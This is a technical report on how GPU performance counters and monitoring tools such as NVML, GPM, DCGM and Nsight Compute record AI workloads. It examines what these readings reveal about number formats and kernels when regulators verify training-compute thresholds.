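# What hardware performance counters reveal about numeric precision, sparsity and custom kernels in AI workloads

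## How an AI chip counts its own work

A hardware performance counter is a small register on a chip that counts events, such as clock cycles in which a given unit was busy, instructions completed or blocks of data fetched from memory. Chip designers include counters so that programmers can find out why a program runs slowly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI training, have many of them. Because counters record work as it happens, they are an obvious source for measuring how much computing an AI developer has used. But they also record what kind of work the chip did, and developers put a lot of effort into choosing efficient kinds. A report of how much a chip computed might therefore also reveal how the developer made the computing efficient.

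Outsiders want this quantity mainly because some rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. Models have become more capable as compute has grown, which gives regulators a reason to set a threshold. US Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ operations and required developers to report any system trained with more. That requirement was temporary, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, but proposals for AI rules and treaties still rely on such thresholds. A threshold is of little use unless a verifier, the party that checks whether a developer keeps to the rule, can confirm the figure without taking the developer's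 word for it. But developers have a reason to refuse such checks, since O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry about trade secrets. A rival who learned that a leading developer trains with four-bit numbers, for example, would know where to look for savings.

### Inside a GPU

A GPU has many identical processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, connected to a large shared memory. The A100, which researchers still use for measurements six years after its introduction, has 108 multiprocessors (NVIDIA, 2020). NVIDIA's current chip, Rubin, has 224, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference improvements*.

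A kernel is a program launched on a GPU. A matrix multiplication typically runs as one kernel, and training a model involves launching kernels repeatedly. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains that threads are grouped into blocks, that all threads in a block run on the same multiprocessor, and that each block is divided into warps of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together. Many instruction counters therefore count an instruction once per warp rather than once per thread.

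Each multiprocessor has four partitions, each with its own scheduler, registers and set of circuits, called pipes, that execute instructions. In each clock cycle the scheduler looks for a warp that is ready and issues its next instruction to a suitable pipe. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* lists more than a dozen pipes. The FMA pipe (for "fused multiply-add") handles most ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and integer multiplication, the ALU pipe handles logic and other integer work, and a load-store pipe moves data. Another pipe computes functions such as sines and converts between some kinds of number.

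Tensor cores are separate units that multiply small matrices in one go, and they do most of the arithmetic in AI. On the A100, each tensor core completes 256 multiply-adds per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. Each multiprocessor has four tensor cores, which together complete 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, compared with 64 for its ordinary 32-bit units. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the chip's 108 multiprocessors, running at about 1.41 billion cycles a second, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, the A100's published 16-bit peak.

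Most developers do not write kernels from scratch. NVIDIA supplies tuned kernels in libraries such as cuBLAS and publishes CUTLASS, a set of building blocks for programmers who want to assemble their own. A custom kernel is one that a developer wrote or tuned instead of taking it from a standard library.

### One matrix multiplication, from memory to result

Neural network layers consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls a fundamental building block. To multiply a matrix A with M rows and K columns by a matrix B with K rows and N columns, the chip multiplies each row of A by each column of B, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result has M × N entries, and each takes K multiply-adds. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the total is 2 × M × N × K. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows each, that is about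 137 billion operations. The total is the same for every number format and for every kernel that uses this method and skips nothing.

Both matrices start in the GPU's main memory, which on the first A100 holds 40 gigabytes and delivers 1,555 gigabytes a second. The tensor cores can process numbers faster than memory delivers them, so a good kernel fetches each number as few times as possible. It cuts the result into rectangular tiles and, as NVIDIA describes, gives each thread block one tile to compute. If each tile is 128 by 128 entries, the example has 1,024 of them, or nine to ten for each of the A100's multiprocessors.

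To compute its tile, a block copies a piece of A and the matching piece of B through the chip's caches into shared memory, a small, fast store inside the multiprocessor. The tensor cores multiply the two pieces and add the products to a running total, and the block repeats this with each pair until it has covered all K columns of A. The running total usually has more bits than the inputs. In NVIDIA's table of A100 tensor-core modes, products of 16-bit inputs can be added to a 32-bit total, and products of 8-bit integers always are. Ordinary pipes then apply any scaling or conversion, and the block writes the finished tile to main memory.

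Counters at every stage record how much data was read from memory and how much was found in cache, how many instructions were issued to each pipe, how many cycles the tensor cores were busy, and how many cycles warps spent waiting. Two kernels that compute the same matrix can produce very different counts, depending on the tile size and on how well the programmer overlapped fetching with arithmetic.

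### Number formats and their speeds

A number format sets how many bits represent each number and how the chip uses them. In a floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold the digits, or mantissa. Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can represent, while extra mantissa bits make those numbers more precise.

Scientific computing relies on FP64 and FP32, which use 64 and 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and its largest finite value is 65,504. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, so it covers the same range as FP32 but is accurate to only two or three decimal digits. TF32 combines the exponent of FP32 with the mantissa of FP16. Programs store TF32 numbers in 32 bits, and the tensor cores use 19 of them. FP8 has eight bits. FP4 has four, enough for only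 sixteen distinct patterns, so developers group FP4 numbers into small blocks and store a shared scale factor with each block. INT8 has no exponent and stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a scale factor stored separately.

Halving the width of a number format roughly doubles the peak speed. The same wires and registers carry twice as many numbers, and a multiplier for short mantissas takes up much less silicon, so designers can fit in more of them. Memory traffic also falls, since each of the 4,096-row matrices occupies 34 megabytes in FP16 and 17 in FP8 or INT8. However, narrow formats cause more rounding error and leave more numbers out of range, so training a large model well with them takes skill.

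The A100's peak rate is 19.5 trillion operations a second in FP32, 156 trillion in TF32, 312 trillion in FP16 or BF16, and 624 trillion in INT8. The eightfold jump from FP32 to TF32 comes mostly from moving the work from the ordinary pipelines to the tensor cores. After that, each halving of the stored width doubles the rate. At these peaks, the example's 137 billion operations take about 7 milliseconds in FP32, 0.44 in FP16 and 0.22 in INT8.

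The A100 has no FP8 or FP4 mode. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 and H200 list FP8 at twice the FP16 rate, and the later B200 and Rubin add FP4.

| Format | Bits | A100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 9.7 (19.5 on tensor cores) | 37 | 33 |
| FP32 | 32 | 19.5 | 75 | 130 |
| TF32 | 32 stored, 19 used | 156 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| FP16, BF16 | 16 | 312 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 8 | none | 4,500 | 17,500 |
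| INT8 | 8 | 624 | 4,500 | 250 |
| FP4 | 4 | none | 9,000 | 35,000 |

*Peak rates per GPU without sparsity, in trillions of operations a second. B200: one eighth of NVIDIA's figure for an eight-GPU board, halved where that figure assumes sparsity.*

According to NVIDIA's specifications, the B200's arithmetic rate doubles at each step down in precision from TF32 to FP4. This doubling is a design choice, and Rubin departs from it. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin runs FP8 at more than four times its FP16 rate, while its INT8 rate has dropped to a seventieth of its FP8 rate, although both formats use eight bits.

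The choice of format matters a good deal to anyone enforcing a threshold. The US order counted both integer and floating-point operations, and Kimpson and colleagues count a multiply-add as two operations whatever the format. Ten thousand Rubin GPUs at full peak would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations in BF16 and a little over three days in FP4. Real training runs fall well short of peak, but the ratio between formats is large enough that hours of use are a poor guide to operations without knowing or assuming the format.

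Developers also use structured sparsity to reduce computation. In the 2:4 form that NVIDIA's chips support, at least two of every four weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are zero. Because the pattern is regular, the chip can store the weights in compressed form and the tensor cores can skip half the multiplications.

A mixture of experts is a model design that splits some layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights while using only a small part of them for each token.

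Sparsity makes specification sheets harder to interpret, because a "sparse" peak includes multiplications that the chip skips. The A100's peak FP16 rate is 312 trillion operations a second dense and 624 trillion sparse, but the chip does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases. Rubin's headline FP4 rate of 50,000 trillion operations a second is also sparse, and its dense rate is 35,000 trillion.

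### Raw counters, ratios and profiles

A raw counter gives a total, such as the number of instructions executed or the number of cycles in which a unit was active. The chip counts separately for each copy of a unit, and software reports the sum, average, minimum or maximum of those counts. A ratio divides one count by another and is often easier to read. Tensor activity, for example, is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. If they were busy for 200,000 of 1,000,000 cycles, averaged across the chip, tensor activity is 0.2.

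The same tensor activity ratio can describe different patterns of work. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for the company's data-centre monitoring tool, says that 0.2 could mean a fifth of the multiprocessors working at full capacity, all of them working at a fifth of capacity, or all of them working at full capacity for a fifth of the time. The ratio also doesn't give the number of operations. Over one second on an A100 at its peak clock, a tensor activity of 0.2 corresponds to about 31 trillion operations in TF32, 62 trillion in FP16 and 125 trillion in INT8.

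Even when the number format is known, converting tensor activity into operations is approximate. In a sample run in the same manual, an A100 under an artificial FP16 load shows a tensor activity of about 0.93 and a speed of about 253 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 0.93 by the published peak would give 290 trillion. The most likely reason for the gap is that the published peak assumes the chip's highest clock speed, which a heavily loaded chip often cannot hold, so the conversion also requires the actual clock speed.

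A counter profile is the full set of counter values for a workload or a single kernel. A per-kernel profile reveals much more than an average over time. Suppose a matrix kernel runs for a quarter of a second with a tensor activity of 0.8, and kernels that never use the tensor cores fill the rest of that second. The average tensor activity over the second is 0.2, but a per-kernel profile lists each kernel's duration and activity separately. It can also include the instruction mix (the proportion of each kind of instruction), the use of each pipe, the memory traffic, the reasons why warps stalled, and the number of threads and registers the programmer asked for. With NVIDIA's profiler, a programmer can trace some of these figures to individual lines of code.

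Collecting that much detail is slow because the hardware can record only a limited number of counters at once. The profiler runs the same kernel several times, counting something different on each pass and restoring memory contents in between so that every pass starts from the same data. NVIDIA notes that the hardware counters themselves add very little overhead. The repetition adds more, as do measurements that require extra instructions inside the kernel. AMD's data-centre GPUs offer comparable measurements, but AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* says that some, including floating-point operation counts, are missing on certain models.

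## Which counters are collected today and who receives them

Data centres collect telemetry, meaning counter and sensor readings that software regularly takes from running chips and sends elsewhere. Operators use it to find faulty or idle GPUs. A verifier would probably start with the same readings, because the software that collects them is already in place.

NVIDIA's basic monitoring interface, NVML, mostly gives physical readings such as power and temperature. DCGM, its data-centre monitoring tool, adds averages from the performance counters. Its per-kernel profilers record far more than either, but they slow the chip too much to run all the time.

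### NVML and its newer counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the simplest readings from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) are enough to recognise AI training. They read nine signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, multiprocessor and memory clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the bus that connects a GPU to the rest of its server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides these signals, and reading them did not measurably slow the workloads.

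The nine signals are coarse. GPU utilisation, for instance, is the share of time in which at least one kernel was running, so it can reach 100% even if that kernel occupies only one multiprocessor. None of the signals directly gives the number format or the kinds of instruction used.

However, since October 2022 NVML has provided more than physical readings. It now includes a set of functions called GPM, which work on Hopper chips such as the H100 and on later generations. The metrics listed in NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* include the share of time the multiprocessors spent on integer, half-precision and double-precision tensor operations, and on ordinary FP64, FP32, FP16 and integer arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*, a program takes two samples more than 100 milliseconds apart, and the library calculates the averages over that interval. If the host has divided one GPU among several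 customers, it can sample each customer's part separately. A developer who agrees to report "only NVML data" may therefore be agreeing to report something about its number formats.

RWTH Aachen University in Germany already uses GPM in production. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents readings taken every minute for four weeks from 52 machines with four H100s each. Wassermann and colleagues prefer GPM to DCGM partly because it needs no extra software. GPM's counters also accumulate continuously, so readings a minute apart still include every burst of activity between them.

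GPM's raw percentages can mislead, though, because they measure how busy the multiprocessors are as a share of clock cycles, and the clock speed changes with the load. The Aachen group compared GPM with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's per-kernel profiler, on a range of scientific programs and benchmarks. GPM's raw figure for multiprocessor use differed from the profiler's by 28 percentage points on average. After the group corrected for clock speed and for idle time between kernels, the difference fell to 2.3 points. Tensor utilisation seemed to depend on the clock in the same way, so anyone who receives GPM figures without clock speeds should treat them as rough.

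### Averages from DCGM

DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) reads the performance counters with little overhead for the workload. It reports once a second by default and can report as often as every 100 milliseconds. NVIDIA describes the results as averages over each interval and warns that they do not identify the kernel, instruction or line of code that caused a value.

NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists hundreds of numbered fields, one for each type of reading. Most cover temperatures, memory errors and network links. The fields that describe the computing itself start at 1001. Field 1004 measures tensor activity for all types of tensor instruction combined. Field 1005 gives the share of cycles in which the main memory was sending or receiving data.

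Fields 1006, 1007 and 1008 cover the ordinary FP64, FP32 and FP16 pipes. Integer work also raises field 1007, because the FP32 pipe handles some of it. Field 1008 excludes half-precision work on the tensor cores, where most 16-bit AI arithmetic happens, so it could stay near zero while a model trains in BF16.

Fields 1013 to 1015 divide tensor activity by instruction type. Field 1013 covers IMMA, the integer instructions, field 1014 covers HMMA, the half-precision instructions that handle FP16 and BF16, and field 1015 covers DFMA, the double-precision instructions. Field 1016 measures the activity of the ordinary, non-tensor integer pipe.

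Fields 1084 to 1096 hold running totals instead of averages. Field 1084 counts elapsed clock cycles on the multiprocessors, and 1085 counts those in which at least one warp was active. Field 1086 counts cycles with any tensor activity, and fields 1087 to 1090 count them by instruction type. Fields 1091 and 1092 count PCIe traffic in bytes. Fields 1093 to 1096 count cycles on the ordinary integer, FP64, FP32 and FP16 pipes.

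Running totals would suit an inspector who visits rarely, because nobody has to record anything between visits. Suppose that between two visits the count of elapsed cycles rises by 100 billion and the count of half-precision tensor cycles rises by 40 billion, with both counts covering the same multiprocessors. Half-precision tensor activity then averaged 0.4 over that period. With ratios, the inspector would need an unbroken series of readings to calculate the same average. However, NVML's totals count from the last reboot, so the inspector would have to know about every restart.

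NVIDIA has renamed many of these fields, and both the old and new names are in use. The tensor activity field was called `DCGM_FI_PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE` and is now `DCGM_FI_PROF_TENSOR_UTIL_RATIO`. Its field number is still 1004, so an agreement that lists permitted readings would do better to identify them by number.

### The missing FP8 field

NVIDIA's newest chips run both FP8 and FP4, but none of the profiling fields from 1001 to 1096 is specific to either format. GPM splits tensor use by the same instruction types as DCGM's running totals.

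The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which documents a monitoring dashboard at a Harvard research institute, suggests otherwise. It lists a field for FP8 tensor activity under the name QMMA, though the dashboard displays it only "if available". It also lists an activity ratio for DMMA instructions, which NVIDIA's catalogue offers only as a running total. The page labels this ratio TF32/FP32, although the D in DMMA stands for double precision. The page is therefore better read as a list of names the dashboard looks for than as proof that DCGM supplies them.

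DCGM has no documented field for FP8 or FP4, according to *Field Identifiers*, which NVIDIA treats as the authority on what fields mean. Work in those formats should still count towards field 1004, which covers any tensor pipe. NVIDIA's catalogue does not specify whether this work also counts towards one of the narrower fields.

### Counters that take turns

DCGM cannot always read every field at once, because the hardware can count only certain combinations together. On the V100, an older data-centre GPU, it cannot read multiprocessor activity and tensor activity at the same time. On the T4, it can read those two together with FP32 activity, but it has to read FP64 and FP16 activity at a different time. An administrator can print the permitted combinations for any GPU.

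When a user requests fields that cannot be collected at the same time, DCGM switches between them, sampling each for part of the time and estimating the rest. The estimates should be close for a training run that repeats the same steps for weeks. They become unreliable at short sampling intervals, and NVIDIA warns that DCGM may then return zeros. A zero at these intervals could mean that the pipe was idle or that its counter was not being sampled, so an inspector who adds up such readings could undercount the work.

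Developer tools cause gaps as well. Nsight Compute needs the same counters as DCGM, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's profiling while a programmer uses Nsight Compute. The pause applies to the whole monitoring process, not to a single GPU, and DCGM returns blank values until someone resumes profiling. A developer can therefore have an innocent reason for gaps in its telemetry, and a rule that relies on DCGM would need to specify how to treat them. Wassermann and colleagues saw no such conflict between GPM and the developer tools.

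### What operators switch on

Many operators run DCGM Exporter, which publishes selected DCGM fields for a monitoring system to collect, instead of querying DCGM by hand. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, the fields it publishes by default include tensor activity, memory activity, PCIe traffic, power, energy, temperatures and clock speeds. The FP64, FP32 and FP16 pipe ratios and the running totals are off, but the configuration file has a line for each that the operator can activate. Fields 1013 to 1016 are not in the file, so an operator who wants them has to add them, although the running totals for the same pipes give equivalent information.

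With the default settings, an operator can see how busy the tensor cores were but gets no direct breakdown by numeric format. The operator can add that breakdown with a few edits to a text file.

The exporter can also attach labels that identify whose work was running. On clusters that use Kubernetes, the common software for managing containers, it can add the names of the container and the customer's workspace, and on scientific clusters it can add a job number. Because these labels can link a chip's readings to a customer, a privacy review should check them as carefully as the fields.

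Other monitoring products draw on the same source. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, the company's Run:ai software for sharing GPUs among teams shows FP16, FP32, FP64 and tensor activity once an administrator enables these metrics. Datadog, a commercial monitoring service, includes tensor activity among the fields it recommends to customers. Operators that use an outside service like this already send some counter data outside their company.

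### Per-kernel profilers

Nsight Compute records many counters separately for each kernel, and NVIDIA keeps adding detail. NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute 2025.3* introduced a view that shows the instruction mix beside the source code. The newer release, described in NVIDIA's *Updates in 2026.2*, can measure the size of machine instructions and breaks down the moments when warps could not issue an instruction.

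Collecting per-kernel counters slows the workload. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues built in 2026, identifies AI workloads from 24 of these counters. Rahman and Tajdari report that its use of Nsight Compute adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so an hour of work takes between 13 and 54 hours. No company would accept that delay for a training run that occupies thousands of GPUs for months.

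The slowdown from profiling gives a developer limited protection, because training repeats the same kernels and profiling a single step captures most of them. A ten-second step would take nine minutes at 54 times its normal duration. An agreement that rules out continuous profiling should therefore also address short samples.

### What Fleet Intelligence sends to NVIDIA

NVIDIA also receives telemetry through a service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on each enrolled machine collects the data, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each item and the reason for collecting it. Some items describe the machine: its name, its private and public IP addresses, its software versions, and the model and serial number of each GPU. The rest are readings the program takes repeatedly, mostly from DCGM.

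Many of the reasons concern faults. Memory errors help an operator decide which GPUs to retire, and temperatures help to explain why a chip has slowed down. NVIDIA's reasons for the profiling fields are different:

| Reading | NVIDIA's stated reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Any tensor activity | Analyse deep-learning kernels and check that software libraries use the tensor cores |
| Half-precision tensor activity (HMMA) | Analyse the performance of training and inference in FP16 and BF16 |
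| Integer tensor activity (IMMA) | Analyse and tune inference with models converted to low-precision numbers |
| Double-precision tensor activity (DFMA) | Study scientific workloads that use FP64 on the tensor cores |
| FP16 pipe | Distinguish ordinary FP16 work from FP16 work on the tensor cores |
| Integer pipe | Optimise kernels with a lot of integer or address arithmetic |

All of these are reasons for tuning software, and a service that only looked for broken chips would not need most of the readings. Fleet Intelligence therefore collects format-specific tensor fields that the exporter's shipped configuration omits. It also collects serial numbers and network addresses, so NVIDIA could in principle tell which enrolled machines run mostly integer inference and which run 16-bit training.

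How much this matters depends on terms that the *Data Collection Rationale* does not cover. It applies only to enrolled machines, which suggests that an operator has to take some step to join, but it does not state whether enrolment is always voluntary or whether an operator can leave out particular fields. It also gives no retention period and does not identify who inside or outside NVIDIA can see the data. If a developer rents its GPUs, the cloud host may be the one that enrols them, so the developer would need to ask about enrolment in the rental contract.

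### AMD and Google

AMD's profiler offers detail similar to Nsight Compute's. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* explains how the profiler accounts for the time of each wavefront, AMD's counterpart to a warp. The profiler counts the cycles in which a wavefront was active, stalled (on a memory operation, for instance), or unable to issue an instruction, perhaps because a pipe was full. These counts should add up to the wavefront's total cycles. They show where a kernel loses time, and tuning the kernel well changes them.

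AMD's profiler counts floating-point operations on some GPUs. These counts are closer to what a compute threshold refers to than the busy cycles in NVIDIA's DCGM fields, but a verifier could not rely on them across AMD's whole range because only some models provide them.

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents most of them out through its own cloud, so it is usually both the vendor and the host. A TPU customer that wants to keep its methods from the chip's vendor has fewer options than one that rents NVIDIA chips from an independent cloud. Google's monitoring shows customers how busy the matrix units and memory are, and its XProf profiler breaks a program into individual operations.

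### Who can read what

Access to the counters depends mainly on who controls the operating system. Since Linux driver 418.43, NVIDIA has by default required administrator rights to profile with the GPU's counters, and its *Manage Performance Counters Reference* cites security as the reason. An administrator can open the counters to all users or, using a method described in NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, grant profiling rights to a particular user or group.

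An owner who runs a GPU in-house is its administrator and can read all its counters. Access for a tenant, a customer who rents GPU time, depends on the type of rental. A tenant with administrator rights on a rented machine can change the setting without the host's help. The cloud company Crusoe explains how to do this on an H100 in its guide *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*. A tenant who rents only a container shares the host's driver and has to ask the host to change the setting. In *Enable NVIDIA Nsight Compute Profiling for Your Customers*, the programmer msaroufim urges GPU hosts to lift the restriction, which takes one command and a restart on each machine.

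GPM may be an exception, because NVIDIA's documentation of its functions mentions no administrator requirement. Yet GPM reports tensor use by type of instruction. A host that wants to stop ordinary users from reading these figures should test its driver version.

A host that controls the driver can monitor its tenants continuously. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues analyzed a month of DCGM readings from Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with 1,792 GPU nodes. The readings included tensor activity and the FP16, FP32 and FP64 pipes, and were taken every ten seconds, an interval that administrators set and users cannot change. They contained no job numbers, but the researchers assigned them to 75,703 jobs by matching times and machines against the scheduler's records. They then classified each job by whether arithmetic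 or memory limited its speed, and found that memory limited 81% of them. Removing job labels from telemetry therefore protects tenants very little if the recipient also has the schedule.

The host can collect less data in some arrangements. If it assigns a whole GPU to a tenant's virtual machine, the driver runs inside that machine, so the host generally needs the tenant to run a monitoring program there. In confidential-computing mode, which shields a tenant's work from the host, the performance counters are off.

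An outside inspector receives only what the owner or host passes on. Rahman and Tajdari explain that readings from an honest host are fairly trustworthy, because a tenant who wants to hide training controls its own programs but not the host's operating system. A company that owns its hardware controls all the software, so it could switch off the monitoring or send invented figures. Their method works against such an owner only if the chip itself prevents both. NVIDIA's documentation for DCGM and NVML describes tools for operators who want accurate data about their own machines, and an inspector cannot assume that an unwilling operator will run them honestly.

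| Field or reading | Who can read it directly | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| NVML basic signals: utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clocks, PCIe traffic | Programs that can query the driver | Available without configuration |
| NVML GPM: tensor use by type of instruction, ordinary pipes | Programs that can query the driver, as far as NVIDIA documents | Available on request on Hopper and later |
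| DCGM 1004 and 1005: any tensor activity, memory activity | Administrator; NVIDIA on enrolled machines | On in the exporter |
| DCGM 1006 to 1008: FP64, FP32 and FP16 pipes | Administrator; NVIDIA on enrolled machines | Off in the exporter, with a line ready to activate |
| DCGM 1013 to 1016: integer, half-precision and double-precision tensor activity; integer pipe | Administrator; NVIDIA on enrolled machines | Absent from the exporter's shipped file |
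| DCGM 1084 to 1096: running totals of cycles and PCIe bytes | Administrator | Off in the exporter, with a line ready to activate |
| Nsight Compute: many counters for each kernel | Administrator, and users with profiling rights | Closed to other users |

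## How counters reveal the number format

Tensor cores use different machine instructions to multiply BF16 and FP8 numbers, so an observer who can see which instructions ran can often identify the number format directly. If the observer can see only how busy the tensor cores were, as with DCGM Exporter's default fields, they have to combine that figure with other data, such as the number of tokens processed or the energy used, to infer the format.

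### Instruction families and their counters

NVIDIA's tensor instructions have names ending in MMA, for "matrix multiply-accumulate", and the letter before MMA indicates the number format, such as H for half precision. FP8 work runs as QMMA, the name the Kempner Institute's dashboard checks for. The FP4 instructions appear as OMMA in megacpp's *nvfp4 inference*, a developer's notes on running models in FP4.

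The names also change with the chip generation because the way chips issue tensor instructions has changed, according to a reply in an NVIDIA developer forum thread about two similarly named tensor metrics. On older chips, a single warp issues each tensor instruction. On Hopper, all four partitions of a multiprocessor issue it together so they can share inputs. Blackwell adds a control unit that takes instructions from a queue and runs each one on one multiprocessor or a pair. An FP16 multiplication therefore runs as HMMA on an A100, usually as HGMMA on an H100, and as UTCHMMA on a B200.

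| Format | A100 (Ampere) | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | DCGM fields with a matching name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | DMMA | DMMA | DMMA | 1015, 1087, 1090 |
| TF32 | HMMA | HGMMA | UTCHMMA | 1014, 1088 |
| FP16, BF16 | HMMA | HGMMA | UTCHMMA | 1014, 1088 |
| INT8 | IMMA | IGMMA | UTCIMMA | 1013, 1089 |
| FP8 | none | QGMMA | UTCQMMA | none |
| FP4 | none | none | UTCOMMA | none |

*Main tensor instruction for each format. All of this work also counts towards fields 1004 and 1086, which cover any tensor activity.*

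NVIDIA's field catalogue uses only the older instruction names, but it is safe to infer that field 1014 on Hopper and Blackwell includes the newer half-precision instructions.

The half-precision fields also count TF32 multiplications, which run as HMMA instructions at half the speed of FP16 and BF16. The same reading in field 1014 can therefore correspond to two operation totals that differ by a factor of two. An observer can usually dismiss TF32 for a large training run, because using it would halve the chip's speed.

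FP8 and FP4 are harder to identify from the counters because NVIDIA does not specify whether they also raise one of the narrower fields. *Tensor Core SHAPE Constraints*, a set of unofficial notes by jvoltci, discusses FP16 and FP8 kernels together and recommends a half-precision counter for checking that a kernel uses the tensor cores. This is at most weak evidence that FP8 work raises that counter.

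Anyone with administrator rights on an H100 or B200 could find out in a few minutes which fields count FP8 work by running a large FP8 multiplication in a loop and watching which fields rise. If none of the narrower fields rises, an observer can subtract the running totals for the individual instruction types from field 1086, and the remainder is FP8 or FP4 work. The same subtraction works with GPM, because Wassermann and colleagues show that its metrics include a total for any tensor use.

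If FP8 work raises the integer field instead, a training run would show heavy integer tensor use. That would be almost as informative, because Kimpson and colleagues do not consider INT8 viable for training a frontier model from scratch. The breakdown would fail to reveal FP8 only if FP8 shared the half-precision field. A developer who counts on the missing FP8 field for secrecy is relying on a gap in NVIDIA's documentation that a short test could close.

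### Metrics with the format in their name

Per-kernel profilers show the number format much more directly. *Tensor Core Flops*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, lists metrics that Nsight Compute 2025.3 offers for the Ampere chip in the RTX 3090 gaming card. These metrics count tensor operations instead of busy cycles, with separate counts for seven input formats: FP64, TF32, FP16, BF16, INT8, INT4 and INT1. For TF32, FP16 and BF16, the metric's name also includes the format of the running total. Most of the metrics have separate versions for sparse and dense operations. The list has no FP8 or FP4 entries because the chip supports neither.

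NVIDIA uses the same naming scheme on Blackwell. In the thread *Why my kernel only show in some Roofline graph*, a developer posting as quan.luo.101 profiled an FP16 matrix multiplication on a Jetson Thor, a small Blackwell computer for robots. The metric that recorded the tensor work was `sm__ops_path_tensor_op_utchmma_src_fp16_dst_fp32_sparsity_off`. Its name identifies the instruction (UTCHMMA), the inputs (FP16), the running total (FP32) and the absence of structured sparsity. The metric for an FP8 kernel on the same chip should have a similar name with a different source format, but the thread contains no example.

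The Thor profile also shows how an instruction mix can make a tensor-core kernel look like an FP32 program. The tensor cores did nearly all the arithmetic, although only about 2% of the almost three million instructions were tensor instructions and about 17% were ordinary FP32 multiply-adds. Each FP32 instruction performs 32 multiply-adds, one for each thread in the warp, while a single Blackwell tensor instruction can perform around a million.

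The remaining counts suggest the output format. The 524,288 FP32 instructions amount to 16.8 million multiply-adds, exactly one for each entry in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The kernel also executed half as many conversion instructions, 262,144, which is the number needed to convert the entries to a 16-bit format two at a time. Most likely, the ordinary units scaled each finished entry once and then stored it in 16 bits.

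To convert an instruction count into an operation count, an observer must know exactly which variant of the instruction ran. When cuic3 asked for a conversion factor in *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, the reply was that it differs by variant and by chip. HMMA.16816, the variant on the RTX 3090 in the other thread, performs 2,048 multiply-adds, and the smaller HMMA.1688 performs half as many. The metrics that count operations avoid this problem. AMD's profiler separates matrix instructions by type of operation, so an observer can read the format on AMD's chips too.

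Even these metrics describe only the multiplication, and a developer may store the numbers in a different format. *Blocked-Scaled Matrix Multiplication*, a tutorial for the GPU kernel language Triton, explains two ways to multiply numbers that share scale factors in small blocks. A kernel can convert the numbers to a wider format before multiplying them. If it converts FP4 weights to BF16, the tensor counters register half-precision work, although each weight takes only about four bits in memory. On Blackwell, a kernel can instead use instructions that apply the scale factors and multiply in one step, which would show up as low-precision work.

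Low-precision inputs do not always run at the speed of the narrowest format either. Blackwell's tensor cores support a six-bit format, FP6, as well as FP8 and FP4, according to *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025). NVIDIA's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* lists seven types of tensor instruction, one of which accepts mixtures of these three formats. Even when its inputs are FP4, this type runs at the B200's normal FP8 rate, which is twice Hopper's. An observer who learns that a developer uses FP4 therefore can't assume that the chip's FP4 peak applies.

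### When only total tensor activity is available

An observer without a breakdown by instruction type can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

**operations = tensor activity × peak rate of the format × (actual clock ÷ clock assumed in the peak) × time**

The observer can read the activity, the clock speed and the time from DCGM. The peak rate depends on the number format, which is one reason verifiers want developers to declare the format.

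Suppose a B200 reports a tensor activity of 60% for an hour while running at 90% of the clock speed used to calculate its published peaks. In BF16, with a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second, the formula gives 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. In FP8 it gives 8.7 × 10¹⁸, exactly twice as many. The activity figure alone can't show which total is correct.

The number of tokens processed can decide between them. Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the chip is training a model with 8 billion weights, each token needs about 48 billion operations, and each format implies a different number of tokens:

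| Format | Operations in the hour | Tokens processed | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 91 million | 16 GB |
| FP8 | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | 182 million | 8 GB |
| FP4 | 17.5 × 10¹⁸ | 365 million | 4.5 GB |

*One B200 at 60% tensor activity and 90% of its rated clock, training a model with 8 billion weights. The FP4 row assumes the chip's full FP4 rate, with an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights.*

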